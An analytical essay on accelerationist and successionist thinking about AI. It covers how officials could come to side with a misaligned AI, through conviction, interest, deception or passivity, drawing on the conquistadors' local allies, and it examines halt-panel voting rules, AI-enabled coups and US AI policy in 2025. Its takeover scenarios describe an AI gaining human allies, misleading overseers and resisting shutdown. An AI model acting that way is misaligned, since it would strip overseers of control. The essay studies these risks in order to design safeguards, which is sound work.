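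Jezos and bayeslord defend free markets by citing a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. As they state it, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness within it. Suppose half of an economy consists of firms growing at 1 percent a year and half of firms growing at 3 percent. After a year, the faster firms make up slightly more than half, and average growth has risen from 2 percent to about 2.01 percent. If every firm grew at 2 percent, the average would not change. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that regulation slows progress by making everyone more alike.

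Selection of this kind works only if the population survives its failures. When a bad restaurant closes, the others carry on, but an AI that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Their other, more familiar arguments against central control are serious and don't depend on thermodynamics. They argue that officials have incomplete information and rely on crude models of a chaotic economy, and that corruption at the top spreads downwards.

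### From what happens to what ought to happen

The argument uses "favours" to mean "makes more probable" in its first step, but by the fifth and last step, a favoured outcome is one that people ought to bring about. A reader made this objection underneath the *Notes* with a story about a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines, because the universe wills that her body should feed younger living things. The doctor spends the rest of the visit explaining nitrogen, and his explanation may be true, but it gives her no reason to die.

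Verdon replies that thermodynamics applies whether we like it or not. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people are free to disbelieve in gravity but will obey it anyway, and that e/acc only tries to "point out what is" and plot a course from there. But engineers who take gravity seriously still build aeroplanes, and nobody thinks the law of gravity obliges us to fall. Knowing which way a system tends to go helps people get what they want from it, but they still have to decide what they want.

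He has a better argument, which is about prudence. Things that grow will make up more of the future and things that don't will disappear, so anyone who wants to survive should help civilization grow. This is reasonable, but it depends on wanting someone in particular to survive. A person who wants humans to survive has reason to support growth only as long as it includes humans.

Lex Fridman raised this difficulty by citing Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argues that natural selection favours AIs over people. Verdon answered that the market selects AIs much as people bred wolves into dogs, since companies keep running only the systems customers find useful. That may well describe AI in 2023, but it depends on people remaining the customers, and companies run by AIs could eventually do much of the buying.

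Critics also ask why anyone should help along something inevitable. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) accuses the movement of treating innovation as a fixed path that people must accept. Verdon's position is less rigid. He calls the physics a statistical tendency, and he set out to spread optimism because he thinks pessimism about the future makes a bad future more likely. But if the outcome depends on what people believe and do, they have a real choice that the laws of physics don't settle.

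Verdon would measure progress by how much energy a civilization uses. He thinks effective altruists go wrong by counting pleasure and suffering, which could lead them to approve of people scrolling TikTok forever. He is right that energy use is harder to fake, but a planet covered in factories with nobody living on it could score higher than one full of contented people. Jezos and bayeslord say that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones in evolution. They give no evidence for this, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a hastily built successor to fall short on consciousness.

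### Verdon and the "biological substrate"

The most quoted line in the *Notes* is that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". A substrate is whatever a mind runs on, such as a brain or a computer chip. Verdon counts himself among the movement's "post-humanists", who believe that intelligence must move into machines to spread to the stars. Jezos and bayeslord compare a preference for the human form to the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They add that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared being surpassed.

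This comes close to Sutton's view of succession and would allow for human extinction, though the *Notes* contain no call for it. By the end of 2023 Verdon sounded more moderate. He thought that people would most likely augment themselves with AI and live alongside entirely non-biological machines. He even argued from human welfare, defending acceleration as a duty to the far larger number of humans who could exist if civilization grew.

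In the same interview, Fridman asked Verdon about armies of chatbots posing as people online. Verdon replied that language models should have free speech too, because "synthetic intelligences" would eventually make good points about how to steer civilization and "we should hear them out". A misaligned AI seeking allies in government would need officials who were willing to listen to it in this way.

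### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen, who co-founded the web browser company Netscape and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote the most widely read statement of accelerationism. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on October 16, names Land, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord among the "patron saints" of the outlook. Andreessen also took Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" and reversed its meaning. In Land's version people serve the machine for a while, whereas Andreessen writes that "all the machines work for us" and calls the techno-capital machine perhaps the most pro-human thing there is.

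Andreessen thinks only technology can keep an economy growing forever, because rich countries have shrinking populations and natural resources are limited. Better technology also raises living standards by making goods cheaper, which amounts to a pay rise for everyone who buys them. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep about 2 percent of the value it produces and everyone else gets the other 98 percent. He hopes for 50 billion people or more, on Earth and later on other planets. His vision does not include replacing humans, and he insists that people will always be the masters of technology.

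Andreessen argues that delaying AI kills people, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His argument leaves out deaths that AI might cause. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly eight billion. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Andreessen doesn't weigh that risk. He dismisses it, listing "existential risk" among the slogans of a six-decade "demoralization campaign".

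His reassurance about jobs is weaker than he makes it sound. He writes that comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others, guarantees high employment whatever the technology. The principle does imply that people would have something to trade, but it doesn't set a minimum for what they would earn. If a machine could do a day's work for a few cents, nobody would pay a person much more than that for the same work.

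In his manifesto, Andreessen denies that his philosophy is political or utopian. Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Fortune* the day after it was published, in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The manifesto lists statism, central planning, tech ethics and the precautionary principle among its enemies, so it is hard to see how a government could follow it without taking a political side. Andreessen's firm also invests in technology companies, which gives him a financial interest in light regulation.

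### What the label committed anyone to

Supporters added "e/acc" to their names or profiles on Twitter. The New Atlantis reports that the movement caught the attention of technology figures including Andreessen; Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator; and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former official. It also reports that some of the people it lists added the tag. The investor Joe Lonsdale had Verdon on his podcast and recommended e/acc as an antidote to gloomy science fiction. Studio Dirt quoted a Twitter user who joked that such labels were "pronouns for tech people".

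Much of the appeal was emotional. Verdon had met engineers at large technology companies who felt that everyone considered them bad people, and he wanted an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes". He also wanted to fight, and the movement's name is a jab at effective altruism. E/acc's followers called anyone who favoured caution a "doomer" or a "decel", short for decelerationist. In March 2023, the musician Grimes warned the founders that they were frightening people into demanding regulation and that powerful people were watching.

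The quarrel reached a wider public that November, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman. Verdon blamed effective altruists for what he saw as their control of the board. In *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, the technology writer Molly White dismissed both movements as a philosophical veneer over Silicon Valley's usual impulses.

Adopting the e/acc label committed a person to very little. The movement had no membership or formal organization, and Verdon invited people to break away and start their own versions. He described its style as "meta-irony", which leaves outsiders unsure whether anyone is serious. In an informal Twitter poll, followers split roughly evenly between left and right. Bayeslord complained about tweets claiming that e/acc opposed alignment work, which the founders considered valuable engineering. Someone with "e/acc" in their profile might have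 wanted to see machines inherit the universe, to get cheaper nuclear power, or just to annoy effective altruists, so the label is poor evidence that they would side with a misaligned AI.

Support for effective accelerationism is better evidence of someone's views on government control than of their views on AI replacing humanity. Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he wanted "separation of AI and state". Asked about requiring AI developers to spend a fixed share of their funding on safety, he called the 30 percent figure arbitrary and said that companies would spend as much as it took to give their customers the reliability they needed. He opposed treating openly available models as military technology. He argued that safety is "the perfect cover for centralization of power" because a regulator can always ask for a little more of it. He feared a cartel of big companies and officials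 more than he feared AI. Some people who take the danger from AI far more seriously than he did share this worry about regulatory capture.

### Buterin's alternative: d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism* six weeks after Andreessen's 2023 manifesto. He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delay can be deadly, and he complained that American regulators are too slow to approve drugs and vaccines. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as much as its speed. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty, and solar panels became cheap after decades of deliberate research and public funding. He doesn't believe an "inexorable" techno-capital machine would have produced either result.

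He also thinks AI differs from earlier inventions because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake ours. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 to 10 percent on average. Even a friendly superintelligence worries him, since he expects people living under one to end up as pets. In his view, keeping humans formally in command wouldn't help for long. He compares the AI's position to that of an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old child, and he suspects that the adult, given enough time to talk, could persuade the child to sign a paper setting the adult free.

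Buterin's answer is "d/acc", in which the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He thinks developers should work first on technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. He wants better vaccines and air filters against pandemics, stronger encryption and secure hardware against hackers, and tools such as Community Notes, which adds corrections to misleading posts when users with different politics agree on them. He argues that it is easier for places to be free when they are easy to defend, as in mountainous Switzerland. The idea of speeding up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones comes from effective altruists, who call it differential technology development.

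This puts him at odds with both e/acc and plans to hand AI to one trusted body. He ran nine small polls on social media, asking whether people would prefer that a single group monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year lead or that everyone wait ten years. A majority chose the delay in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them. His respondents weren't representative of the public, but he plausibly concluded that people may resist licensing schemes because they distrust whoever would hold the licences.

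Verdon's remedy for concentrated power is competition between many AIs, so that each keeps the others in check. Buterin doubts that this balance would last. The share of Ethereum's network run by its leading program fell from over 70 percent to under 45 percent, but only because people worked to stop any single program from running most of the network. If AIs can improve themselves, the strongest might pull ahead before anyone could respond.

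Buterin admits that defensive technology doesn't solve the problem of superintelligence. His tentative solution is for people to merge with AI, first through brain implants and perhaps later by uploading their minds, which makes him one of the posthumanists in Torres's second group. In January 2025, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025), he proposed making the developers, deployers and users of AI legally liable, and building a "soft pause" into industrial computer hardware that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent. Somebody would have to decide when to use the pause, and in 2023 he had objected to plans that give a small group extreme power and hope it is wise.

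## 2022 to 2025: the argument that those in charge could side with a misaligned AI

Some people worried that a small group with the power to call a pause might never call one, because some of its members had sided with the AI. Between 2022 and 2025 this worry grew into an argument, mostly in posts and comment threads on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people discuss risks from AI.

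In stories about AI takeover, a rogue AI usually had to overpower or trick people, and anyone who understood what it was doing would want to stop it. Writers on the forums objected that some people would knowingly help a rogue AI. They called these people quislings, after the Norwegian politician who governed for the German occupiers in the Second World War. If such people could hold office, strong AI governance might itself be dangerous, though that inference needs more care than the rest of the argument.

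### Local allies of the conquistadors

The historical comparison is older than the rest of the argument. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) looks at three European commanders who beat much larger and richer states in the early 1500s: Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, was answering people who thought an AI starting out in one laboratory would need godlike technology to overcome everyone else.

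The conquistadors did not have godlike powers. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June of that year, Kokotajlo points out that they fought mostly with swords and that their guns took two minutes to reload. He describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A commander wins a small battle, gains allies from it and takes them into the next one. According to the discussion that followed the talk, native allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army.

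Many of those allies came from Tlaxcala, a group of city-states hostile to the Aztecs. University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* describes how the elder Xicoténcatl, ruler of one of the states, allied with Cortés with the support of another ruler, Maxixcatzin. Xicoténcatl's son opposed the alliance and, as commander of the warriors, was best placed to refuse. He still led ten thousand of them into the Aztec capital in 1521.

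Oxford University Press (2021) calls it a myth that the Tlaxcaltecs were traitors to their people. Mexico had many rival peoples who looked for outside help against their neighbours, and the Tlaxcaltecs owed the Aztecs no loyalty. Siding with Spain was also not obviously foolish, since Spain gave Tlaxcala a favoured status after the conquest and treated it better than other places.

This makes the comparison more worrying than a story about traitors. A government that feared a rival state more than it feared AI could make the same choice as the Tlaxcaltecs with a clear conscience. Elsewhere in the Americas, leaders who were losing a civil war offered the British a foothold in return for military help, and their opponents then had to turn to the French to keep up. Everyone could see where this was leading, but any side that stopped alone risked losing to rivals who still had European help.

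There are reasons to be cautious about applying this history to AI. Kokotajlo warned that he was no historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI. He had picked successful expeditions, and guessed that half a dozen to a dozen others wandered the Americas, found little and starved. The Aztec and Inca empires were also fairly new and widely hated, which made allies easier to find. Local rulers could understand and bargain over the gold, land and converts the Spaniards wanted, but people might not understand what a misaligned AI wanted.

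### Four ways an official could end up on the AI's side

Conviction, interest, deception and passivity rest on different assumptions, and a safeguard that closes one route can leave the others open.

Someone who sides with a misaligned AI out of conviction helps it while knowing roughly what its goals are. They might share those goals or, more troublingly, care little about them and be devoted to the AI itself, as to an old companion. This route assumes that such people hold the posts that matter and would accept the particular AI in front of them. Successionist philosophy supports that assumption less than one might expect, since Faggella's successor has to be worthy and Shiller's has to be happier and kinder than we are.

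Much milder views could still affect officials' decisions. Matthew Barnett, a founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, compares the arrival of AI to the adoption of farming, which he thinks was worthwhile despite the enormous damage it did. He considers human extinction a small but credible risk, and writes that it would be very bad but would "not be the same as losing all value in the universe". An official who agreed with him might want stronger evidence than other people before shutting down a promising system, even with no wish to betray anyone.

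Officials may side with a misaligned AI because it serves their interests, even if they have no sympathy for it. An official may protect a system because it is winning a war or making the country rich, which requires only ordinary short-sightedness. Helping an AI in the hope of a later reward requires more, because the official must expect the AI to win and to keep its word afterwards.

A thought experiment makes the second kind of bargain seem less absurd. Imagine that aliens with repugnant values rule over you and are building an AI. You might well help the AI against them. Individual aliens could sincerely promise to look after you if you stayed loyal, but if their society is as bad as ours at keeping collective promises, you would have little reason to rely on them, whereas the AI might at least give you something.

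One objection is that an AI able to make trustworthy deals with a few helpers could make them with everybody. It could sell its labour, buy property and gain influence lawfully while people retired in great comfort, and it is hard to call that outcome a catastrophe. But early on, an AI that wanted peaceful coexistence and an AI that wanted everything would make the same promises, and both would keep them for as long as people could punish a breach. A careful official would therefore learn very little from the AI's good record. Someone facing prison or defeat, however, may accept terrible odds, so even a worthless promise can win their help.

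An official who detests the idea of machine rule might still protect a misaligned AI if misleading evidence convinces them that it is safe, or that the people warning about it are lying. This doesn't require the official to have unusual values. It requires that the AI can mislead people faster than they can check its claims, or that they rely on AI to do the checking. Researchers have begun to measure how well AI persuades people, though a volunteer in an experiment has less at stake than a minister and fewer advisers. Deception is an especially difficult problem for institutions because the same false report can reach every official at once, so a larger committee may be no harder to fool.

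Those in charge could also side with AI passively, without deciding to. The fullest account of this is the 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment." It argues that states and companies serve people tolerably well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers, and that this need weakens as AI takes over that work. Losses of human influence in one area then speed up losses in others, because wealth buys influence over culture and politics, and changes there make it easier for AI to take on more of the economy. The paper warns that people could lose their influence for good without a sudden AI takeover.

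Government officials could come to side with a misaligned AI through a series of decisions that each seem reasonable to them, such as renewing a contract or closing an office that the software has made redundant. By the time anyone wants to switch the system off, hospitals and the tax service can't run without it. An official who then declines to shut it down has in effect sided with the AI, even if nobody asked them to choose.

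The account assumes that AI replaces people almost everywhere, that anyone who holds back loses to competitors, and that nobody corrects course in time. Some critics doubt the last assumption. They argue that if each person had an AI that reliably served them, they could ask it where a policy was leading, and it would warn them before it was too late. Defenders answer that many AIs would instead serve companies and agencies, whose aims match the public's less closely than they seem to. Other critics accept that most people would lose power, but expect it to go to a few people or to plainly misaligned AIs, rather than to no one. In all of these versions, inaction helps whichever system is already in place, and a misaligned AI could benefit from that without having done anything to cause it.

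Vetting appointees might catch a few people with strong convictions, and conflict-of-interest rules address the simplest bribes. Neither would help against deception, which calls for tests run by people who don't depend on the AI being tested. The most useful measure against passivity may be a licence that expires, so that the AI has to stop unless officials renew it.

### Whether capture makes governance dangerous

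*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* makes a careful case against strong controls. It was written by an expert on the computing that AI training needs, who played a leading role in advising the US government on export controls for AI chips. The post objects to presenting the choice as one between the current pace, with a large risk of disaster, and a slowdown whose only drawback is a short delay. Some proposed slowdowns would put the world's supply of computing power under close control. Whoever ran that system would have immense power and might use it to stay in charge forever, particularly while democracies are weakening. The author thinks this danger is probably greater than the one the controls would prevent, since a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction.

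The post explains why AI chips are harder to control than uranium, which governments already track and which supporters of controls often cite as an example. Large quantities of uranium are useful for bombs and for generating electricity, and inspectors can track them without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips have many more legitimate uses. The author spent months looking for a technical method that would detect only the dangerous uses while preserving everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. The post still accepts some export controls and rules requiring sellers to know their customers. A later reply, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, maintains that ordinary consumer hardware could stay outside the controls, but concedes that this might have to change if production approached about twice its 2026 level.

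The tyrant in this argument is human, but a misaligned AI could take the tyrant's place. An agency that monitored every large data centre in the world would collect more information than its staff could read. The agency would need AI to sort through it, and that AI would be at the centre of the strongest enforcement system ever built.

One way to tell whether a power is dangerous is to compare a world where the wrong people hold it with a world where it doesn't exist. If an official whose only power is to order a company to shut down an AI system sides with the AI, the system keeps running, as it would if nobody could order a shutdown. The official's capture makes the safeguard useless but gives the AI little that it lacked before.

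People who believe there is a way to stop an AI may drop other precautions, so a stopping mechanism that doesn't work can be somewhat worse than none. An official who can choose which systems to stop might also use that power only against the misaligned AI's competitors.

That second abuse amounts to a monopoly, and some laws would create one openly. If a government licenses a single AI project and bans the rest, and a misaligned AI or its allies then gain control of the licence, no rival laboratory will be left to expose the problem or build a defence. A power to shield a project does similar damage, because officials who can classify its safety records, override local laws or block lawsuits can stop other people from restraining it. Powers to compel go further, because officials could use them to make unwilling companies install the system and unwilling soldiers carry out its instructions.

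A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *B* be the good that a power does in honest hands, after subtracting the cost of honest mistakes. Let *H* be the harm it adds in captured hands, compared with a world without it, and let *c* be the chance of capture. The power is worth creating if

(1 − *c*)*B* > *cH*, which is the same as *c* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

For a bare power to stop, *H* is close to zero, so the power is worth having even if capture is likely, though in that case it will seldom work. If captured use of a power would do as much harm as honest use does good, the power is worth having only if the chance of capture is below 50 percent. If captured use would do nine times as much harm, the limit falls to 10 percent. The *Draconian measures* post in effect gives *H* an enormous value, which makes even a modest suspicion of capture enough reason to reject the power.

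So the claim that officials may side with an AI is a reason to give them broad powers to stop AI and few other powers, but it doesn't support a general conclusion about governance. The same test applies to the plans of late 2026 that would let governments block risky training runs. The claim is also a reason to keep working on the technical problem, because an AI that really is aligned doesn't need a loyal official to oversee it in a crisis. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* backs significant effort to hold back AI's capabilities but rejects the view that safety researchers should more or less give up on making AI safe and campaign for restraint instead.

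### Five office-holders and a switch

Even a power only to stop an AI has to belong to somebody, and if several people share it, the voting rule makes a great difference. In an illustration with invented numbers, five office-holders oversee an AI that has turned out to be dangerous, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of siding with it.

Suppose five people share the authority to halt an AI, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of siding with it. If any one of them can halt the AI, the halt fails only when all five side with it, a chance of 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent. If a halt takes a majority, it fails when three or more side with the AI, a 0.9 percent chance. If all five must agree, one person siding with the AI blocks the halt. The chance that none of them do is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the halt fails 41 percent of the time.

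No rule helps if one faction, sympathetic to the AI, appointed all five. If there is a 5 percent chance of that, the chance of failure under the rule that lets any one of them act rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00001, which is about 5 percent, or roughly 5,000 times what it was.

Loose rules also make it easier to halt a safe AI by mistake. Suppose that when the AI is safe, each office-holder has a 10 percent chance of wrongly wanting to halt it, again independently. The last column shows how often a panel that has not been packed would halt a safe AI.

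| Votes needed to halt | Dangerous AI keeps running, independent panel | Dangerous AI keeps running, with 5% chance of a packed panel | Safe AI halted by mistake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 44% | 0.001% |

The rule that works almost perfectly against independent defectors also stops a safe AI two times in five. If the panel met every quarter and each review was independent, the chance of at least one mistaken halt in a year would be 88 percent, compared with about 3 percent under majority rule. A panel that mistakenly halted safe AIs this often probably wouldn't keep its powers for long.

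Whether requiring two votes to halt a system is better than requiring a majority depends on the stakes. The two-vote rule prevents 0.81 more failures in every hundred dangerous cases, but causes 7.29 more mistaken halts in every hundred safe ones. If one system in a hundred is dangerous, the two-vote rule is worthwhile when letting a dangerous system run is at least 891 times as bad as halting a safe one. That condition is easy to meet if the possible failure is human extinction and a mistaken halt means a month's delay, but not if the failure would be an expensive mess at a bank.

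Once packing is possible, adding more members hardly helps. A panel of fifty would still fail 5 percent of the time if one faction could choose all fifty. Dividing the appointments among several bodies addresses the problem directly. Deception can have the same effect as packing. Five honest people who rely on the same AI for their briefings may all make the same error, and a calculation that assumes independent 10 percent chances is then of little use.

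The rule for lifting a halt matters as much as the rule for imposing one. If any member can stop the AI but three can restart it, three defectors are enough to keep it running, and the top row of the table gives the same result as the third.

### When the AI serves the human

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, examines the reverse danger, that a head of state, a general or the leader of an AI company could use obedient AI to seize a country.

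Coups are difficult today because even dictators need soldiers to obey, civil servants to carry out decisions, and workers to keep the economy going, and all of them have some power to refuse. Replacing these people with AI systems loyal to one leader could remove that check. A leader inside an AI company might also have loyalties secretly built into its systems, and those could pass from one generation of systems to the next until they reached the armed forces. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan better than everyone else. All three routes depend on AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion and weapons design.

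In one of the report's scenarios, a popular president orders AI into every part of the executive branch and demands that it put presidential directives first, with minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts, under pressure from the president, let the plan go ahead. None of the judges wants a coup, yet by not stopping the plan they help a human usurper, much as the same passivity would help an AI.

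An AI-enabled coup and a takeover by misaligned AI differ in who ends up in charge, but they may be hard to tell apart while they are happening. People might use an AI for a coup without realizing it is misaligned. Forethought expects that such a coup could succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, an online summary of the report, thought that a person attempting a coup would probably make a takeover by misaligned AI very easy. This is plausible, because the plotter would want to get rid of the inspectors and independent commanders who might have caught either the plotter or the AI.

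The same commenter noted, more hopefully, that if AIs took over a country on someone's orders and then handed power to that person, this would be some evidence that alignment was working. The evidence would be weak, because an AI that found a human ruler useful in taking over the first country might still find one useful in taking over the second.

Once secure, a human usurper could replace even his closest allies with AI, and a misaligned AI would have no more reason than he would to keep the officials who had helped it. This is a practical warning for anyone tempted to help either one out of self-interest.

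The safeguards overlap as well. Davidson's summary, *AI-enabled coups*, gives the example of alignment audits, which could find either a loyalty planted by a human or a goal nobody intended. Forethought also wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. It advises against a single centralized AI project unless other risks make one necessary. These recommendations fit the test for captured powers because they restrict monopoly and command while leaving many people able to object.

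One recommendation for preventing coups, however, could increase the risk from misaligned AI. Forethought wants AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone plant secret loyalties or bypass security. An AI that can refuse its leaders is safer when a leader turns bad. But if the AI itself is misaligned, a legitimate leader could find it harder to correct, and the AI could defend its disobedience as respect for the law. Requiring AI to accept shutdown, whatever else it refuses, would ease this conflict, provided the right people can order the shutdown.

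### Davidson's comparison of human and AI takeover

Davidson had already published a rough research note with Forethought in January 2025, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which compares a world ruled by a person with a world ruled by an AI. He leans, with limited confidence, towards thinking that the AI would be less bad.

He begins by arguing that people fall well short of their own moral standards, while current AI models are patient, honest and kind by comparison. He traces the difference to training. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can watch it far more closely than society can watch a growing child. He admits that developers may come to reward superhuman systems for fooling them.

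Only some people and some AIs would seize power, so it is better to compare those groups than the averages. Davidson thinks we know less about the values of future AI than about human values, so the range of possible AI values is wider and the worst of them could be much worse. Another example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse the result. If values are scored so that higher is better, people might average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AIs 1 with a standard deviation of 2. If anyone who scores below −1 grabs power, about 16 percent of each group would do so. Those people average roughly −1.5 and those AIs roughly −2, even though the typical AI has better values than the typical person.

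Davidson disagrees about how the cut-off works. He thinks whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on its respect for law, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on how good its long-term goals are. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, but they might still have given it decent values. Human usurpers are likely to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless. Some would be sadistic or vengeful, which he considers less likely in an AI. He also expects that an AI clever enough to take over would avoid some disastrous blunders, though a person who took its advice could avoid them too.

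Davidson himself raises a serious difficulty. Developers are running out of internet text, and he expects them to train future AI largely on automated tasks with automated scoring. This could produce drives such as finishing on time and using resources efficiently, but not kindness. An AI like that might fill the future with activity that no human would value. He still expects some kindness to survive from the rest of its training, but this is a guess about systems that didn't exist when he wrote. A human dictator who already has everything may also have less reason to be cruel than one still fighting for power.

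Another objection concerns the people alive at the time. Most dictators want subjects, or at least a family and an audience, but an AI with alien goals might want none of these. Someone who cares mainly about present lives could therefore prefer even a bad human ruler to such an AI. That preference might not hold for someone who cares mainly about the very long run, especially since AI could keep a dictator's wishes in force indefinitely.

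Davidson's comparison could become a reason for siding with an AI. An official convinced that the president was about to stage a coup might leave a suspicious AI system running in the hope that it would seize power first. But Davidson compares worlds in which somebody has already taken over, and an official who can still stop both takeovers does not need to choose between them.

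## 2025 to mid-2026: accelerationists in the United States government

In January 2025, people who wanted AI built fast and with few rules took charge of AI policy in the United States. Much of what they did is on the public record.

The best known was David Sacks, whom Donald Trump chose in December 2024 as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks is a venture capitalist, a former PayPal executive and a co-host of the podcast *All-In*. He became a special government employee, a part-time status limited to 130 days' work a year. Lai and Lowenkron (2024) reported that he would not have to sell his investments or disclose them publicly. Sriram Krishnan, who came from Andreessen's investment firm, joined him as a senior policy adviser. Michael Kratsios ran the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

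### The repeal of Biden's safety order

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked the order on AI safety that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. Among other things, Biden's order required companies to tell the government when they trained very powerful models and to share the results of their safety tests. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the AI order as one of 78 items and gives no reason for revoking it. In his introduction to the list, Trump criticizes diversity programmes, open borders and climate rules but doesn't mention AI.

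Trump signed a second order three days later, this one entirely about AI. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) makes it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump told Kratsios, Sacks and the national security adviser to look for anything agencies had done under Biden's order that hindered this aim. The agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind it. He also gave the three officials 180 days to write an action plan.

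Biden created the reporting system by executive order, and Trump removed it the same way, without needing Congress. A check on AI that is meant to survive a change of president therefore has to be written into law.

### Vance's reasons

Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy at an international AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

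He promised that AI would create jobs, expected it to make workers more productive and better paid, and said it would "never replace human beings". He said authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda, and that countries that bought cheap technology from them would end up chained to a master. He was also worried about censorship. He recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black, and promised that American AI would be free from ideological bias.

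Vance's last reason was that regulation can favour incumbents, the companies already ahead. He said these companies were often the loudest in asking for safety rules, and urged politicians to ask whether a rule would help the public or the incumbent. That is a fair question, but a rule can do both. A large company may be able to afford a test that would ruin a start-up, and the test may still catch a dangerous model. An official who rejects the rule because an incumbent asked for it won't learn whether the test works.

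The Associated Press (2025) called the speech a rebuke to Europe, which was tightening its rules. More than 60 countries signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not.

### The AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan came out on July 23, 2025, at an event that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts ran with a group of legislators and technology investors. *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) describes patriotic music and a crowd that stood and cheered for Vance. The guests included the heads of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Sacks told the audience that losing the AI race would have "unthinkable" consequences.

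Sources differ on who wrote the AI Action Plan. Goldman credits Sacks and Krishnan. Wikipedia's article *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, an adviser in Kratsios's office, as the main staff drafter. A copy that Chiang posted online is signed by Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was then both secretary of state and acting national security adviser.

The AI Action Plan contains more than 90 recommendations in 28 pages. CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, reproduces many of them. Agencies were to look for federal rules that slowed AI down. The Federal Trade Commission was to review Biden-era investigations to see whether they burdened AI companies too much. Government departments were to buy language models only from developers who kept "top-down ideological bias" out of them. Caleb Withers, one of the researchers,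 didn't envy the civil servants who would have to apply that rule, since models often pick up unintended political leanings from their training data.

The plan also encouraged open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. There are good reasons to want such models, and Withers thought it right to try to catch up with China's. But once thousands of people have copies of a model, no regulator or chief executive can recall it.

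Parts of the plan support safety. Its introduction calls for constant vigilance against "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said that a call for major investment in interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), control and robustness was at the heart of the plan. That is a generous reading, because the plan's first recommendations are about cutting red tape, but the plan does include this research programme, which could help someone detect a misaligned AI. The plan is much less clear about who would have to act if one were detected.

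Sacks justified rapid AI development mainly by pointing to competition with other countries. In Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), he argues that the United States must win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. In the official release, the White House (2025) also quotes him on the aims of putting American workers at the centre and avoiding "Orwellian uses of AI". His argument for racing assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it, so it fails if that AI is misaligned.

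### Attempts to override state laws

With almost no federal law on AI, states had begun writing their own. Republicans in Congress tried to stop them with a clause in the 2025 budget bill that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the clause after Senator Ted Cruz failed to find a compromise, Construction Dive reports.

The Action Plan pursued the same goal by proposing to withhold federal AI funds from states with "burdensome" AI rules, though it said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS thought the threat's force would depend on how much funding the administration classified as AI-related, and he expected that amount to grow.

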